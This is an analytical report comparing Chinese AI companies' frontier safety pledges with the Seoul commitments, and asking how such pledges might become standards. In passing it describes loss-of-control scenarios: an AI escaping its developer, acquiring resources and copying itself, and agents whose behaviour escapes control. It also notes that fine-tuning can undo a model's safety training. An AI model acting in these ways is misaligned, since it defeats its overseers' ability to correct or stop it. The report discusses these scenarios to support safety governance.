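# Chinese AI developers' frontier safety commitments and their path into international standards

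## Background: company promises, formal standards and the Chinese bodies involved

Frontier safety commitments are public promises by AI developers to look for severe dangers in their most capable models and to act on what they find. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese signatory when one set of commitments was announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. A few other Chinese companies, such as 01.AI and MiniMax, signed later. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a domestic set in December 2024 through the AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), and others have joined since.

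A promise of this kind can become a formal standard, which companies that made no such promise may then use. China already writes many AI standards. In November 2026 an official of the State Administration for Market Regulation, the agency that oversees Chinese standards, said that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to People's Daily Online's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). The total covers all kinds of AI, and 49 of the 78 concern applications in particular sectors, so it gives little information about work on severe risks. It is still unclear whether the practices that Chinese firms have promised can become standards that others use, and whether those standards would resemble Western practice or compete with it.

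### Frontier AI and frontier risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, though some definitions are broader. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also includes leading specialised models and the agents and robots that developers build on frontier models, and it sets no minimum computing power. The Conference is a China-based organisation, and contributors to the paper included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent.

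Frontier risk means severe, large-scale harm from such models, mainly through biological, chemical or cyber misuse or through loss of control. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) define an AI catastrophe as an event that could cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. They chose this threshold to fit both the top tier of China's natural disaster plan and California law.

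Biological weapons are the standard example of misuse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report* that several developers added safeguards to new models before release in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a system that escapes its developer's control, acquires resources on its own and copies itself. The World Internet Conference considers the triggers of such catastrophic risks poorly understood, but it recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep a way to shut the system down. These measures would be familiar to Western developers. The recommendation carries a disclaimer that it does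 not represent the position of any institution or country.

### Promises, frameworks, standards and laws

A voluntary commitment is a promise that several companies make by signing a common text, often with a government or industry body as host. It binds only the companies that sign, and the penalty for breaking it is damage to the company's reputation.

A frontier safety framework, or scaling policy, is a developer's published policy on how it tests for frontier risks and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. A threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. A framework might say that once a model can get a novice most of the way to making a dangerous pathogen, the company will restrict access to the model and tighten security around its parameters. The framework binds only the company that wrote it, and the company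 can usually change it. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Breaking a framework used to carry no legal penalty in itself, but California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it.

A consensus standard is a technical document that a recognised standards body approves once the interested parties generally agree on it. Companies, officials and researchers typically draft it together. Anyone may use the standard, and the standard alone does not require anyone to follow it, but a company that departs from it may lose a certificate or a customer.

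A law or binding regulation comes from the state, binds everyone within its scope and carries penalties. The central Chinese regulation on this subject is the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the measures require providers whose public services could sway opinion or mobilise people to register their models and pass a security assessment before release.

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

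Standards and laws overlap more than these definitions suggest. A regulator can require a result and rely on a standard to specify how a company shows that it has achieved it. China's Interim Measures work this way. GB/T 45654, a recommended national standard of April 2025, supplies the criteria for the assessment before release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated an earlier Chinese document on the same subject and introduced its procedures as ones that AI companies "must adopt". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it has to prove by other means that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

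Buyers can also make a standard compulsory. If a ministry or bank writes one into its tenders, anyone who wants the contract must comply, and a certificate lets a seller prove compliance without having to persuade each customer separately. Similar commercial incentives already exist in Chinese AI testing. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of government-linked institutions, attributes companies' willingness to take one state-run set of tests largely to the chance to show good scores to potential customers.

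Articles 27 and 36 of the National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) require companies to announce which standards they implement and make them civilly liable if their products or services fall short of the announced requirements. A company that publicly adopts a voluntary standard can therefore be liable for failing to meet it. It is uncertain how far this would apply to frontier risk, because the articles concern the technical requirements of products and services. A rule about who inside a company may approve a release, for example, does not fit that description well.

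### The types of Chinese standard

The same law sorts standards by issuer. Four types matter for AI; local standards and companies' own internal ones complete the system.

| Type | Who writes and issues it | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | A ministry or similar body organises the drafting; the State Council, China's cabinet, approves the text or delegates approval | Everyone who makes, sells, imports or provides the product or service |
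| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | A technical committee drafts it; the national standards authority issues it | Nobody by default; the state encourages its use |
| Industry standard | A ministry, for its own sector, where no recommended national standard exists | Nobody by default; the state encourages its use |
| Group standard | An association, industry alliance or similar body, together with companies | Members, if they so agree; others by choice |

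A company that breaches a GB standard can face civil liability, an entry in its credit record and, in serious cases, prosecution. The state may set GB standards only for certain purposes, such as protecting life, property or national security, or meeting the basic needs of economic and social management. Addressing frontier risk would easily fit those purposes, so the choice between GB and GB/T is mainly political.

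Group standards, also translated as "association" or "community" standards, are the easiest for an industry body to produce. The 2017 revision of the law recognised them. Until then, the government held most of the power to set standards, according to *Standards and legislation in China* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. Group standards are becoming more important, and in July 2026 the American standards institute ANSI (2026) asked its members for comments on a Chinese draft that would tighten good practice for the associations that write them.

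A voluntary standard (GB/T) can also be replaced by a mandatory one (GB). In June 2026 the Standardization Administration of China (2026) published a notice of 29 planned mandatory standards, including one for the fitting of orthopaedic braces that will replace a GB/T standard only two years old. The system would allow an AI standard to become mandatory in the same way.

### The Chinese bodies and who answers to whom

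Chinese AI safety has two chains of command, one headed by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC is the main regulator of online services and AI and the chief censor of the Chinese internet. A company must pass its review before offering generative AI to the public. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* names the CAC as the body most likely to act if China ever blocked a model on safety grounds.

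TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and its working group WG9 handles AI safety. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes TC260 as China's most influential AI standards body. TC260 also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is non-binding guidance on AI risks in general and, despite the similar name, is separate from individual companies' frontier safety frameworks.

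The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry) heads the other chain. Its task is to make Chinese industry grow, and it uses standards to help do this. A vice minister said in August 2026 that China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the ministry, has tested AI systems since 2018. CAICT manages the AIIA, the alliance through which the 17 companies signed.

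The AIIA only partly represents industry. New America's *Translation: Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline 'Joint Pledge'* (2019) describes it as apparently "pseudo-official", and the guest list of its February 2026 plenary meeting supports this description. SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* reports that a former vice minister of the industry ministry attended as chair of the alliance's strategic committee, alongside a serving ministry official and the president of CAICT. Under Article 11 of the translated pledge, which was a draft open for comment in 2019, signatories were to help write international, national, industry and group standards and to make principles such as controllability measurable. The idea of turning promises into standards was therefore circulating at the AIIA five years before the 2024 commitments.

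National standards involve both chains, because neither the CAC nor the industry ministry issues them alone. The Standardization Administration of China, which comes under the market regulator, approves the projects and assigns the work. In its June 2026 notice, it put the industry ministry in charge of 21 of the 29 planned standards, on subjects such as woodworking machines and farm equipment. It assigned the only AI project, a mandatory standard on the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), to the CAC's side, where TC260 has 18 months to do the technical work. One project is thin evidence, but it suggests that compulsory rules for AI fall to the CAC, even though the ministry's institute runs the alliance that gathered the promises.

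The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) was launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. It is a network of existing universities, state-backed laboratories and industry ministry institutes, including CAICT. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it mainly represents China abroad, tests no models and has an unclear relationship to the government. It matters here because it convened the session in July 2025 at which the AIIA commitments received their first update.

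A Chinese text could reach the rest of the world through two international bodies, ITU-T and SC 42. ITU-T is the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose members are states. The industry ministry represents China there, which gives CAICT a close connection to ITU-T. SC 42 is the joint AI committee of the standards organisations ISO and IEC. National standards bodies vote in it, so a Chinese company must go through the Standardization Administration of China to influence its work.

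### One word for safety and security

English-speaking engineers distinguish safety from security, but Chinese uses *anquan* (安全) for both. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025 to signal a shift towards national security and crime, but the usual Chinese translation of both names is the same. In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026), a computer scientist at Wuhan University, suggests as a rule of thumb that safety is about whether the system will harm its surroundings, and security is about whether something in the surroundings will harm the system. Zhao wants Chinese engineers to adopt a separate word for security because reviewers might otherwise overlook attacks. For example, if an attacker plants a false software update in a self-driving car, reviewers who see only an "*anquan* problem" may check the analysis of accidents and never ask for evidence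 about attackers.

The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that Western readers see a convergence that does not exist, and cites the December 2024 commitments as a perfect example. The technical documents partly support this warning. The generative AI document that CSET translated lists more than 30 risks. Some are familiar everywhere, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, but others concern how a chatbot should answer questions about China's political system and history. Zhang and colleagues, who are far more hopeful about convergence, also conclude that China's current rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophe.

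*Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so comparisons with Western documents are easy to get wrong. A Chinese company that promises an *anquan* assessment before release could keep its word by testing for biological misuse, resistance to hackers or forbidden political content. The English version of the promise will say "safety" or "security" without specifying the kind of test. The only reliable way to tell what the promise covered is to look at which harms the company tested for and what result would have made it hold the model back.

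Even Zhao's rule does not clearly classify the most discussed frontier risk, that of a terrorist using a model to design a pathogen. The harm runs from the system to the world, which makes it a matter of safety, but the source of the danger is a malicious person, which in Zhao's table is the mark of security. Western developers have not settled the point either, and many of their frameworks use both words.

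## What Chinese companies promised at Seoul and through the AI Industry Alliance

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. Seven months later, 17 Chinese companies agreed to a separate set of commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA). The AIIA text roughly matches the Seoul text on safety teams, testing before release and disclosure. However, it has no rules on when a company must hold a model back, which are central to the Seoul text, so it is not the Chinese edition that some commentators have taken it for.

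### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul text has an introduction and eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three outcomes. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full wording in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Outcome 1, on managing risk, takes up five of the eight paragraphs. Under paragraph I, companies must assess the risks of their frontier models across the whole life cycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment must cover what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it and how well the safeguards work. Companies should also consider results from outside testers and their home governments.

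Paragraph II commits each company to set thresholds in advance at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to check whether its models have crossed them or are getting close. The company has to explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. A threshold can be based on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which the model is used. According to a note at the end of the text, it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached a threshold, so a vague promise to avoid catastrophe would not count.

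Under paragraphs III and IV, a company describes the safeguards that will keep risk within its thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights. When a model reaches a threshold, the company may continue developing and deploying it only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". For example, a company might decide that none of its models may be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. If tests show that a new model can, the company adds safeguards until the risk falls below that threshold. If none work, it stops developing the model and does not deploy it.

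Paragraph V commits companies to keep getting better at all this, and to contribute to and take account of best practice and international standards.

Under Outcome 2, a single paragraph on accountability, companies promise to set up internal governance and assign the roles, responsibilities and resources needed to keep the first five promises. Under Outcome 3, on openness, they promise to tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share what they withhold with trusted parties such as their home government. They also promise to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing their models and in checking that they follow their own framework.

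The only deadline is in the introduction, which required each company to show how it had met the commitments by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The introduction also lists what the signatories regarded as current good practice, such as internal and external red-teaming (in which testers act as attackers or abusers), rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and public reports on what a model can and cannot do.

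The Seoul text also has gaps. It doesn't specify which severe risks a framework should cover, so a company could write one about cyberattacks alone. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own models against them, and the phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times. The definition of frontier AI covers only models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so a developer even a few months behind the leaders could argue that the commitments don't apply to it yet. That argument would have been especially useful to Chinese companies. China Daily, reporting on this year's International AI Safety Report, described the gap between some Chinese open-weight models and the leading closed ones as less than a year.

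### Who signed from China

Zhipu sells language models mainly to businesses. The other 15 original signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with companies from South Korea, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. The organisers had wanted more Chinese companies to sign. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit and that the limited response did not necessarily mean a lack of interest.

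Two more Chinese developers joined just before the deadline. On Friday 7 February 2025, the British government added four companies to its list of signatories. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI and the American companies Nvidia and Magic. MiniMax makes multimodal models and character chatbots. 01.AI specialises in open-source language models, and its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, is a former Google and Microsoft executive. The text they signed required each company to publish a framework by the Paris summit, which opened three days later, on the Monday.

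That update is the last one logged on the British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), so the Chinese signatories are three start-ups. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent are not on the list.

### The AIIA commitments of December 2024

All of those companies did sign commitments in China. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, records that 17 companies endorsed the AIIA's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) provides an English text and lists the signatories under their registered names, some translated so literally that they are hard to recognise. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and 01.AI as "Zero One Everything".

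The 17 signatories, by their more familiar names, were Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance (through its cloud unit, Volcano Engine), DeepSeek, Huawei, iFlytek, Megvii, MiniMax, SenseTime, Tencent, Zhipu, 01.AI, 4Paradigm, the security company 360, China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom. The list extends well beyond frontier developers to companies such as Megvii, which became known for facial recognition, and 360, which became known for antivirus software. Moonshot signed neither this text nor the Seoul one, although Singer ranked its reasoning model with DeepSeek's as a competitor to OpenAI's o1.

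The text opens with a short preamble on the benefits of AI and its unpredictable risks, and six commitments follow.

The first commitment is about organisation. Each company promises to name a leader responsible for AI safety and security, set up a specialised team and manage risk throughout development and deployment. It also promises to take "appropriate" safety measures when it releases a model as open source, and to "define realistic safety risk baselines". These baselines are the document's nearest equivalent to thresholds, but not a close one. The Chinese phrase means something like baselines that suit actual needs. In security work, a baseline is normally the minimum protection that a system must have, whereas a Seoul threshold is the maximum risk that a company may accept. The text also sets no consequence for missing a baseline.

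The second commitment is to have expert teams test every model by simulation and red-teaming before the company releases or updates it. Including updates is a strength, because developers often change a model after launch. But for large models, companies are to concentrate on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, where customers will use the model. The commitment therefore covers testing whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice, while testing whether it would help somebody culture a dangerous virus is optional.

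The third and fourth commitments are the most concrete, and an auditor could check most of what they cover, which is mainly ordinary information security. Companies promise to watch for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted examples in the training data. They also promise to encrypt operational data, control access to it, and stop their models from leaking trade secrets or private information. They will monitor the hardware and software that their systems run on, regularly attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and keep an emergency plan that assigns responsibility and leads to improvements afterwards. Neither commitment covers the theft of model weights, though this omission matters less for a company that publishes its weights.

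The fifth commitment is on transparency. Companies promise to disclose their safety and security measures, clearly explain a model's capabilities, areas of application and limitations, and warn the public of potential risks in model documentation or service agreements.

In the sixth commitment, companies promise to research risks in new applications, such as agents and "embodied intelligence" (AI in robots and other machines). They are to look for "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements". The phrase "uncontrollable elements" is the document's closest reference to loss of control, and it appears as a topic for study. Companies also promise to share what they learn and to build systems that help with society's most pressing problems.

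### The two texts side by side

The table takes the elements of the Seoul text in turn and ends with what only the AIIA text contains.

| Element | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | AIIA commitments, December 2024 | In the AIIA text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Across the life cycle, always before deployment | Risk management across the life cycle; red-teaming before release or update | Yes |
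| Outside testing | External red-teaming; results of outside evaluators considered as appropriate | Specialist testers, with no mention of outsiders | No |
| Thresholds | Level of severe risk that would be intolerable, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines" | Much weaker |
| Safeguards | Must keep risk within the thresholds | Clear processes and measures for mitigation, tied to no level of risk | Weaker |
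| Holding a model back | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below the thresholds | Nothing | No |
| Security of model weights | Controls for unreleased weights, including against insiders | Protection of data and infrastructure; weights not named | Weaker |
| Internal accountability | Roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | A named leader and a specialised team | Yes, and more specific |
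| Public information on models | Capabilities, limitations, appropriate and inappropriate uses | Capabilities, fields of application, limitations, potential risks | Yes |
| Published safety framework | Due by the Paris summit | Disclosure of safety measures, with no set document and no date | No dated duty |
| Disclosure to government | Details too sensitive to publish go to trusted parties, including the home government | Nothing | No |
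| Role of outsiders | Company explains how they take part in assessing risk and compliance | Preamble accepts "the oversight of all stakeholders" | Weaker |
| Research | Priority for societal risks of frontier AI | Risks of agents and embodied AI; findings shared with the public | Yes |
| International standards | Companies contribute to them and take them into account | Nothing | No |
| Training and user data | Nothing specific | Measures against poisoning, leaks and unauthorised access | AIIA only |
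| Incident response | Nothing specific | Emergency procedures and improvement afterwards | AIIA only |
| Open-source release | Nothing specific | Appropriate safety measures | AIIA only |

The earlier example of a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen shows the effect of the missing rows. Suppose that one of the 17 companies discovers this ability in testing and releases the model anyway. It has a safety team, it ran the tests, its data are encrypted and its documentation mentions a risk of misuse, so it would probably have kept all six commitments. It comes closest to breaching the commitment to outline mitigation measures, which it could meet with a simple filter. A Seoul signatory that did the same would have broken its commitments, unless it had set its risk threshold so high that the model stayed below it. In that case, critics could point to the threshold, which the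 company had to publish.

### Convergence, up to a point

Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, read the two texts as a sign of convergence between Chinese and Western developers. He thought the Seoul text had directly inspired the AIIA text, because the two were very similar and in places nearly identical. He noted that China had launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, and he expected the domestic commitments to prepare the ground for more Chinese signatures on the Seoul text in the same way. The 2025 essay *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, discussed below, also states that the AIIA commitments "closely mirror" those of Seoul.

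The Seoul and AIIA texts both include red-teaming, life-cycle risk management, people with assigned responsibility, public information on a model's limits and a closing promise to help solve the world's problems. But much of the shared wording comes from the Seoul introduction, which lists existing good practice. The AIIA text has close counterparts to the first and sixth of Seoul's eight numbered paragraphs and partial counterparts to some others. It has nothing comparable to the second and fourth, which contain the thresholds and the promise not to deploy.

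Singer also describes both sets of companies as promising red-teaming "to identify severe threats", but that is the purpose of red-teaming only in the Seoul text. In the AIIA text, the aim is better performance, safety and reliability, which is much more ordinary quality control.

Further down, he does acknowledge the largest difference, writing that the Seoul commitments are fundamentally about red lines and what companies do when they reach them, while the AIIA commitments go further on data, infrastructure and open source. Concordia AI likewise found the Seoul text stronger on thresholds, but called the AIIA text the strongest collective position that Chinese industry had yet taken on AI safety. Promising safety teams and tests before release was a considerable step for 17 competitors, although the text they signed sets no threshold at which a company must stop.

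According to Singer, the red lines are missing because Beijing wanted AI to lift growth and, after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic, did not want to appear to be over-regulating again. Officials may also have seen blocking a model as their own decision, and a company's promise to do so as unnecessary, because the CAC already reviews generative AI services before launch. But the current rules mostly do not address frontier risks, so this review offers little reassurance about them.

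The best evidence for convergence is what CAICT, which manages the AIIA, did after the signing. It asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety tests. Concordia AI reports that CAICT encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk and referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, two of the best-known Western frontier safety frameworks. Both are built around thresholds, so CAICT knew the AIIA text lacked these and pointed companies towards them. However, it only asked for information and did not place a new obligation on the companies.

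### The July 2025 edition

A revised text appeared on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, in a session that CnAISDA organised. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, presented it with representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and a second think tank under the industry ministry. It had a new title, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. The word "Security" was added only in English, since the Chinese title still uses the single word *anquan* for both "security" and "safety".

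Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) compares the two editions and finds the first five commitments unchanged. The sixth, which covered frontier safety research, now also commits companies to preventing risks in "frontier fields", assessing more thoroughly how people might abuse AI there, and guarding against abuse in high-risk scenarios. Concordia AI notes that the text does not define these risks. Yu, who presented the document, warned at the same session that advanced AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the document does not use any of those terms.

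The revision also removed the references to agents and embodied AI from the sixth commitment, along with the "uncontrollable elements" that companies had promised to study. The new edition is therefore closer to Western frameworks on misuse but further from them on loss of control. The timing is odd, because Zheng Nanning, an engineer who had briefed China's Politburo on AI in April, told the same conference that AI in charge of its own training could exceed the limits of human control. The deletion may just be tidying, since the drafters replaced a list of examples with a general phrase. But the first edition was clearer about whether companies had promised to study loss of control.

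A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation. It commits companies to take part in global discussions of AI safety and to exchange experience and best practice in identifying, assessing and mitigating risk. It also commits them to support public education and skills training to narrow the divide between those who benefit from AI and those who do not. This is the first of the commitments to address international exchanges, which might lead to shared standards. It still does not include formal standards, thresholds, a promise not to deploy or a date for publishing anything.

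Sources disagree on who signed this edition. A website that CAICT and the AIIA launched at the time listed five additional signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. According to Concordia AI, they joined the original 17, which would make 22 signatories, including DeepSeek. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), an essay by researchers who had written a longer paper on CnAISDA, describes DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments".

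A reader who commented on the essay at AI Frontiers called this misleading. The reader said that the new text was a plan for future work that companies had not yet had occasion to sign, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the first one. The comment is unsigned and therefore weak evidence, but the wording of the July text gives it some support. The December promise came from the companies named beneath it, while the July promise came from the members of CnAISDA, which are universities, laboratories and think tanks. The website also grouped its summaries of company practice under six commitments, not seven. Most likely, DeepSeek remained a signatory of the December text and did not take part in the July launch. Nothing in these accounts shows that it withdrew. The list of 22 does not show which companies had accepted the new promises on frontier misuse and international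 cooperation.

### Pledges on AI agents in 2026

In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed separate commitments on the safety of AI agents, the subject that had dropped out in July, under the AIIA's leadership. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* mentions the signing only briefly, without the names or the terms, as an example of the alliance's work on agents before the agent OpenClaw took off. OpenClaw spread so quickly in China that spring that several government agencies issued warnings about it. The pledge came before this and so was not a reaction to it. The companies signed at about the time of the AIIA's plenary meeting on 3 February, where, SESEC reports, both the ministry official and CAICT's president listed stronger industry self-discipline among their priorities for the year.

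In July 2026 the China Internet Association also released a pact on how AI agents collect and use personal data. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance's Volcano Engine and 27 other companies were among the first signatories, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). At the same time, the association released a separate pact for mini-programs, the small applications that run inside larger ones.

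The most detailed of the year's pledges was the Self-Discipline Convention on the Development of AI Agents, released on 4 November 2026 at the World Internet Conference's summit in Wuzhen. It has eight measures and 20 founding bodies, including CAICT. *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news service 快科技, names most of the founders, among them Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Xiaomi and Douyin, the Chinese arm of ByteDance. The report does not name DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI.

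Most of the convention is about getting agents from different companies to work together. Signatories will develop technology and standards that let agents register an identity, find one another, describe what they can do and use compatible protocols. The passage on security is shorter but goes further than either edition of the AIIA commitments. 崔 (2026) reports in *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约*, an article for the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, that the founders undertake to build systems that assess risks in advance, monitor agents as they run and cut them off automatically when they behave abnormally. They will also share information on risks and handle incidents jointly. The dangers they list are agents that exceed their authority, leaks of private data and, in the extreme case, agents whose behaviour escapes control.

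Loss of control therefore reappears, this time with a circuit breaker, a mechanism for stopping a single agent that is already at work. The Seoul promise applies earlier and to the model itself, which the company must not release if it is too dangerous. A circuit breaker also does little to restrain a capable model whose weights are public, because anyone who downloads the model can leave the breaker out. Still, this is the first of these domestic texts to combine a frontier risk, a technical measure against it and a programme of standards, although the standards are mainly for connecting agents and only incidentally for restraining them.

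### Why the domestic text drew more signatures

Seventeen Chinese companies signed the AIIA text on the day of its launch, while three in all have signed the Seoul text. None of the accounts cited here quotes a company on its reasons, so any explanation has to come from the two texts and from the people who asked for the signatures.

The simplest explanation for the difference is that the AIIA asked for less. Companies that signed at Seoul promised to publish a document by a set date, and journalists and rivals can hold that document against them for years. The AIIA's signatories promised a safety team, some testing and a degree of openness, most of which large technology companies tend to have already. This probably explains much of the difference, but not all of it, because many Western companies signed the more demanding Seoul text, and a company reluctant to write thresholds could have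 used that text's loopholes.

The industry ministry backed the promises through CAICT, which Singer argues gives them particular weight in a country where industry initiatives usually follow government priorities. 快科技 describes the agent convention of November 2026 as carrying out an instruction to "strengthen industry self-discipline" in a government policy document on agents. A company can refuse to sign, but it would be refusing the people who test its models and help shape policy for its sector. Britain and South Korea had no similar influence over these companies. The China Internet Association's release of two such pacts together in July also suggests that Chinese internet companies sign them routinely, so signing one more is a small step.

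Companies that sign AIIA commitments early may gain some influence over later rules. Singer traces China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to the AIIA's earlier self-discipline pledge and the recommendations that accompanied it. If he is right, companies that take part in an AIIA text are helping to draft rules that may later bind them, which those that stay away leave to their competitors. The Seoul text offered no similar way to influence regulation in China.

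Singer observes that an idea lasts longer in Chinese policy if people can trace it to Chinese roots. Between May and December 2024, Chinese companies could make frontier safety promises only by joining a list that foreign governments had drawn up. A domestic text became available in December, and six weeks later MiniMax and 01.AI, which had both signed it, joined the Seoul list as well. This sequence fits Singer's prediction that domestic promises would open the way to international ones. But the evidence comes from only two companies, no other Chinese company has followed them onto the British list, and Zhipu had signed at Seoul before there was a domestic text.

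The state's reasons for wanting the signatures had much to do with audiences abroad. According to a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, though its first priority remained innovation and growth. There are traces of this in the July 2025 text. The Chinese preamble calls self-discipline a key to winning the trust of society, which the official English version renders as the trust of "the international community". The effort has had some success, since the International AI Safety Report 2026 cited the 17 companies' commitments and China Daily reported the citation.

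The prospect of recognition abroad may also explain why three companies signed both texts. Foreign governments and customers already knew Alibaba and Huawei, so a place on a British list would have added little for them and might have raised awkward questions at home. A start-up had more to gain from appearing beside Google and OpenAI. This is a guess, but it fits the list of signatories better than the idea that these three worried more about severe risks than the others did.

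## What the Chinese signatories have done since

The Seoul commitments set one deadline, which required Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI each to publish a frontier safety framework by 10 February 2025. In October 2025, AI Frontiers reported that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled its commitments. The first document to come close to fulfilling them, which Zhipu helped to write, appeared in November 2026. By then several Chinese companies, including Moonshot, which had made no commitments, had taken precautions with particular models that went beyond anything they had promised.

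### The missing frameworks

Some signatories from other countries also missed the deadline. AI Frontiers called compliance patchy worldwide, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists only twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. Twenty companies had signed by then, and the list includes 12 of the 17 from outside China and none of the three Chinese ones. MiniMax and 01.AI compare worst, because the American companies Magic and Nvidia joined on the same day as they did and are both on the list. The list doesn't show whether MiniMax or 01.AI has published a framework since December 2025.

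Zhipu (Z.ai) had still not published a framework by 3 June 2026, the evidence cutoff for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Five months later, three contributors from Zhipu and five from Concordia AI published guidance on releasing frontier models with open weights.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) starts from the problem that most safety frameworks rely on controls the developer operates, such as checking who the users are, filtering their requests and withdrawing access. The developer loses these controls once people can download the model. The model keeps its safety training, but anyone can undo that by training it on a small number of harmful examples. The paper therefore recommends testing the most dangerous version that a well-equipped attacker could make from the weights, and setting lower thresholds than for a model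 that stays on the developer's servers.

The thresholds come from a companion framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, in which red lines mark unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines give early warning. The developer places a model in a green, yellow or red zone based on where people will run it, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could absorb any harm. The developer may release the weights of a green-zone model in full, but should release a yellow-zone model in stages or only to vetted users, and should suspend the release of a red-zone model.

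This is much closer to the Seoul text than the AIIA commitments are, because it covers when a developer should hold a model back. It still does not fulfil Zhipu's promise, because Tse and colleagues address developers in general and Zhipu does not undertake to follow their advice. They also ask for a "holistic judgment" of the four factors, so two people could reasonably put the same model in different zones, which the Seoul text was meant to prevent.

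Loss of control is missing from their list of risks, although the companion framework's red lines cover it. They left it out because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That reason is questionable, because a developer can shut down a misbehaving model on its own servers but not the copies that other people run.

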